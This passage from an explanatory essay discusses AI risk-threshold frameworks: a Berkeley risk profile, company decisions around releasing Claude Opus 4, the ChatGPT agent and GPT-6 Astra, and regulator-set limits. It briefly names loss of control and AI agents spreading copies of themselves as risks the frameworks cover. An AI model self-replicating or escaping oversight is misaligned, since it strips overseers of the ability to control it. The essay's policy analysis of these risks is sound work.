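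The profile covers slow harms better than most thresholds do. Its catastrophic factors include weapons and loss of control, but also damage to democratic processes and discrimination that affects many people in the same way.

The profile's limits are vaguer. Companies should prevent risks that they haven't adequately reduced and that have a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes. As with NIST's instruction to stop, each company decides what probability is too high, and using the profile is voluntary. Members of the Berkeley team argue in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that governments should make such standards mandatory and give regulators the power to enforce them.

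Supplements also need frequent additions as the technology changes. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes a newer profile for AI agents, which can set their own sub-goals and pass tasks to other systems. One risk the profile covers is that agents might spread copies of themselves.

### Whether thresholds have changed decisions

All four designs depend on someone acting on the results. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to set up structures and processes for acting on them, because an assessment may otherwise not affect what the company does.

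Two releases in 2025 suggest that thresholds can change a company's safeguards even when the company has not confirmed that a model crossed them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

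Both companies also released their models, so the thresholds led to stricter treatment rather than a halt to release. The same happened at a higher level in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which people can use although it meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Releasing such a model need not be a mistake if the safeguards are good enough, but it means a company can sell a model that crosses the upper threshold in its own framework. These cases don't show how often companies hold models back, since a company may shelve one without publishing the tests.

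It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without thresholds. Anthropic might have added the same protections to Claude Opus 4 anyway. A published threshold does add a promise that outsiders can check, but that promise is worth less if the company can revise it at will. Shortly before Opus 4's release, Anthropic changed its policy so that the stricter security no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders.

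A developer that sets the limit, designs the test, interprets the result and profits from the release has several chances to favour itself, even if everyone involved is honest. Outside review can catch some of the resulting errors, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did.

Nuclear and chemical plants have a stronger arrangement. The operator usually does the calculations, but a regulator sets the limit and can refuse a licence. Because the ministry is paying for the protein-design project, it could write a similar limit into the contract before any testing. Independent testers would measure how far novices get with the model's help, and the developer could not publish the weights if the result was above 35%. The official would no longer need to decide whether a pandemic is "unlikely", and a good answer about data formats could not change the outcome.
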